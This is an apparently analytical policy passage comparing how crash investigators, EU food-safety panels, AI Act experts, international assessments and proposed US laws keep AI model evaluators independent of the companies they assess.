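*INTEGRITY IN GOVERNMENT?* (2016), an article on an air-crash litigation website, claims that the NTSB virtually always finds pilot error because manufacturers influence it. Lawyers who sue manufacturers have an interest in that claim, and recent reports do not fit it. The board blamed the 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport partly on where the FAA had put a helicopter route, according to Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?*. It also criticised the FAA's supervision after a panel called a door plug blew out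 of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024. The FAA was a party to both investigations.

The door plug case also tested the board's power over Boeing, which had built the jet. In June 2024 Boeing gave reporters details of the investigation that the board had not released. The board cut off the company's access to investigative information and barred it from questioning witnesses at a hearing. Exclusion is a real penalty for a manufacturer that wants to know early what went wrong with its aircraft. If CAISSI shut an AI developer out of its tests, the developer would lose much less, because it could still release its model.

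The board can subpoena records, but Boeing said it had none showing who removed the panel at its factory, because nobody had documented the work. A legal right to AI developers' data would have the same weakness unless the law also required developers to keep records, such as those of attempted misuse.

### Counting conflicts at Europe's food agency

Panels at EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, assess products such as pesticides and genetically modified crops. The outside scientists on a panel both weigh the evidence and adopt the conclusion, so their own ties matter more than those of a party to an NTSB investigation.

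In 2011, after press reports of conflicts of interest at several EU agencies, the European Parliament asked the EU's auditors to investigate (European Parliament, *Special report 15/2012 (2011 discharge)*). The auditors examined the agencies for food, medicines, chemicals and aviation and concluded that none managed conflicts adequately, though the food and medicines agencies had the most advanced policies (FoodNavigator, *Best of a bad bunch*, 2012). They urged all four to do more to screen candidates before appointing them. The food agency, EFSA, replied that it already followed many of the recommendations (EUbusiness, *Food safety watchdog among four slammed by EU court*).

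In 2013 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, and the journalist Stéphane Horel reviewed the declarations of interest of experts at the European Food Safety Authority. They found that 122 of 209 experts, or 58 per cent, had at least one conflict of interest, according to the Food Packaging Forum. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Nearly half the experts from the European Food Safety Authority* (2017) put the share at 46 per cent of 211 experts.

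EFSA disputed the campaigners' method. Its spokesperson told FoodNavigator that they seemed to want to exclude people who worked for several respected scientific institutes, and that they had treated attendance at an industry-sponsored event as a reason to bar someone. NutraIngredients quoted the statement in *EFSA defends independence as new data shows 46% of experts have conflicts* (2017).

The campaigners classed 26.5 per cent of the experts, about 56 people, as having a direct financial conflict. Including indirect conflicts raised the total to 46 per cent, about 97 people. A toxicologist whose institute takes some company money may receive none of it, but she may still hesitate to upset a donor that pays for her colleagues. Readers can reasonably disagree about whether to count her. Neither figure shows that a panel reached a wrong conclusion, and the campaigners also found that the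 share of experts with no declared conflict had risen significantly.

In April 2017 the European Parliament demanded that EFSA's panels exclude experts with financial ties to the companies the agency assesses. EFSA's management board adopted new rules that June. They generally barred experts from a panel for two years after working for or advising a company in its field. They also capped company funding at a quarter of the research money an expert managed. Corporate Europe Observatory had already judged the draft rules insufficient.

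According to the campaign site GMWatch, almost half of the 16 members of a more recent panel on genetically modified organisms had been involved in developing such plants, and five had applied for patents. A plant scientist with a patent could gain if regulators are lenient about the technology. But a panel with no members who have modified a plant may struggle to assess one. After Congress limited conflicts of interest on the FDA's committees, the committees lost expertise and did not become more sceptical.

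EFSA can reduce this drawback by inviting a scientist with a conflict of interest as a "hearing expert", who answers the panel's questions but does not help draft or adopt its opinion. The scientist has much the same role as a manufacturer's engineer in a crash investigation.

### Sixty experts and the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives a scientific panel of outside experts a formal way to draw an enforcer's attention to a particular product, a power few advisory committees have. Members must have current expertise in AI and be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. The European Commission appointed 60 members for two-year terms on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Some have industry backgrounds, so the rule does not exclude everyone who has ever worked for a company.

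The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or if it thinks a model meets the act's criteria for systemic risk, which would bring stricter duties. The rules on EUR-Lex require the alert to give reasons and have the support of at least a simple majority. The AI Office can then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model itself. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work.

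Members have some control over topics and indirect access to data. But the Commission appoints them and decides what to do with an alert, so an alert can put a model on the agenda but doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it. The majority requirement should stop one eccentric member from damaging a company, though it might also block an early warning when only a few members understand a new kind of risk.

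It is unclear whether the panel has issued any alerts. Members send them through a secure interface, so the public might not hear of one immediately. The panel's late appointment matters more so far. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from August 2025 until it gained full investigative powers a year later. But the Commission appointed the panel only in June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

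### Two international assessments

The United Nations also has a scientific panel on AI, but it has no power over companies. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, with the United States voting against. The International AI Safety Report began at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, where governments agreed to commission a shared review of the science. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026.

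| | UN scientific panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The General Assembly, from a list that the secretary-general draws up after an open call | The British government chose the chair, Yoshua Bengio; about 30 governments and several international bodies nominate advisers |
| Who pays | The UN, mainly from its existing budget | The British government, which provides the staff |
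| Who may edit | The members write the text | The writers have the final say; advisers and outside reviewers, including companies, can comment on drafts |

Governments have more control over who writes these assessments than over what they say. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, government delegates approve the main summary line by line. This takes days of negotiation and can soften the wording, but it makes the text harder for governments to reject later. A government can more easily ignore a text it had no say in, and the United States declined to back the second International AI Safety Report.

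UN panel members must disclose their interests, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. No single country or company can therefore fill the panel, but it may be short of staff because it depends on the UN's budget. The safety report has had capable staff, but they work at UK AISI, which needs developers' goodwill for access to models. Nothing suggests that this dependence has changed the report's text. Still, if the British government stopped funding the report, Bengio would have to find another host.

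Both groups review evidence that others have produced. If developers keep records of misuse to themselves, neither group can obtain them, however independent its members are.

### Senators ask for outside tests

Several proposals in the autumn of 2026 would give testers legal powers they now lack. On 7 October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called for NIST to write federal safety standards for AI. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The standards would cover cyberattacks, weapons, loss of human control, and AI agents that escape from testing environments.

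Six days later, Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Jay Clayton's task force and to Michael Kratsios. Their requests, listed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, include more money and expertise for CAISSI and independent testing by the centre, the national laboratories and qualified outsiders. The administration does not have to act on the letter, but support from both parties could make CAISSI's budget safer.

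Londono's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Cato Institute, 2026) objected that a federal framework would help only if it overrode state laws, because different rules in each state are costly and confusing. But overriding them would remove a source of evidence if it ended California's requirement that developers report serious incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised an OpenAI proposal for describing how federal law would override state laws in far more detail than how anyone would measure risks, set thresholds or choose assessors.

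Cantwell's audits also require enough auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of assurance levels to show how much an audit can establish. Its plan depends partly on rapid growth in the number of auditors and credible oversight of them. If Congress required audits before there were enough auditors, developers would face long delays or auditors would do less thorough work. Many of the people qualified to do audits would also come from the developers.

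### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined his own proposal on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model (one of the most advanced) when they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or outside testers they license would test it for risks such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. Officials could block its release or even its internal use. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Amodei wanted a defined process for such decisions to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

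He also wants evaluators to work inside every frontier company with "roughly employee-like access", and Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some. This reverses the NTSB's arrangement, in which the company's staff join a public investigation. An evaluator inside a laboratory can see test results before anyone edits them for outsiders, and may hear about a risk that no official thought to ask about. But after months among the engineers, she may come to see things as they do, which Kwak called cultural capture. Moving evaluators between companies would reduce that danger, but they would have to learn new systems each time.

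In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's first version of the plan in September. Amodei had compared outside monitors to bank regulators, and Karpf replied that those regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November plan partly meets this objection, since officials could block a model by law, but it does not settle who would choose and pay the evaluators. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) objects that companies still run their own evaluations or pick the firms that do, and proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Evaluators could then publish unfavorable results without risking their next contract with the company.

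David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but small developers cannot. For example, a $5 million audit would cost a company with $50 billion in annual revenue 0.01 per cent of that revenue, and a company with $20 million 25 per cent. A threshold that exempted small developers would remove most of this problem, and Amodei's proposals are for frontier models. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter, and extending the rules to those models would make Sacks's objection much stronger.

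Sacks's charge fits Stigler's theory, in which companies seek rules that keep out competitors. It does not yet meet Carpenter and Moss's test, because Congress has not passed the plan and nobody has shown that it would leave the public worse off. Sacks also has a stake, because he helps lead a panel of mostly business people that must give the White House a report on AI risks.

A bill's details would be better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than the essay. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a confidential draft that Politico obtained in October would allow officials to block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A high threshold protects developers from officials who exaggerate small risks. It also settles part of the agenda in advance, because testers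 would have little reason to measure harms that could never justify blocking a model. A model that treated millions of job applicants unfairly might not meet the threshold, since people would probably disagree about the cost.

By 2 December none of this had become law. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the administration to veto whatever they passed.

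### What the Paris Call leaves open

Companies can also promise to accept outside evaluation when no law requires it. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration, which sets no shared limits on risk, lacks teeth.

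In one passage, the signatories commit to independent evaluation under the oversight of national authorities, but another requires developers only to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. A developer that gives testers a week with a model could argue that this was its existing practice.

The declaration's promise to publish goes further than anything officials have disclosed about CAISSI's agreements. Signatories agreed to release the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. If they do, outsiders could compare companies' results and see which risks nobody had tested. But the declaration does not define "non-sensitive", so a developer could withhold an embarrassing result by calling it sensitive.
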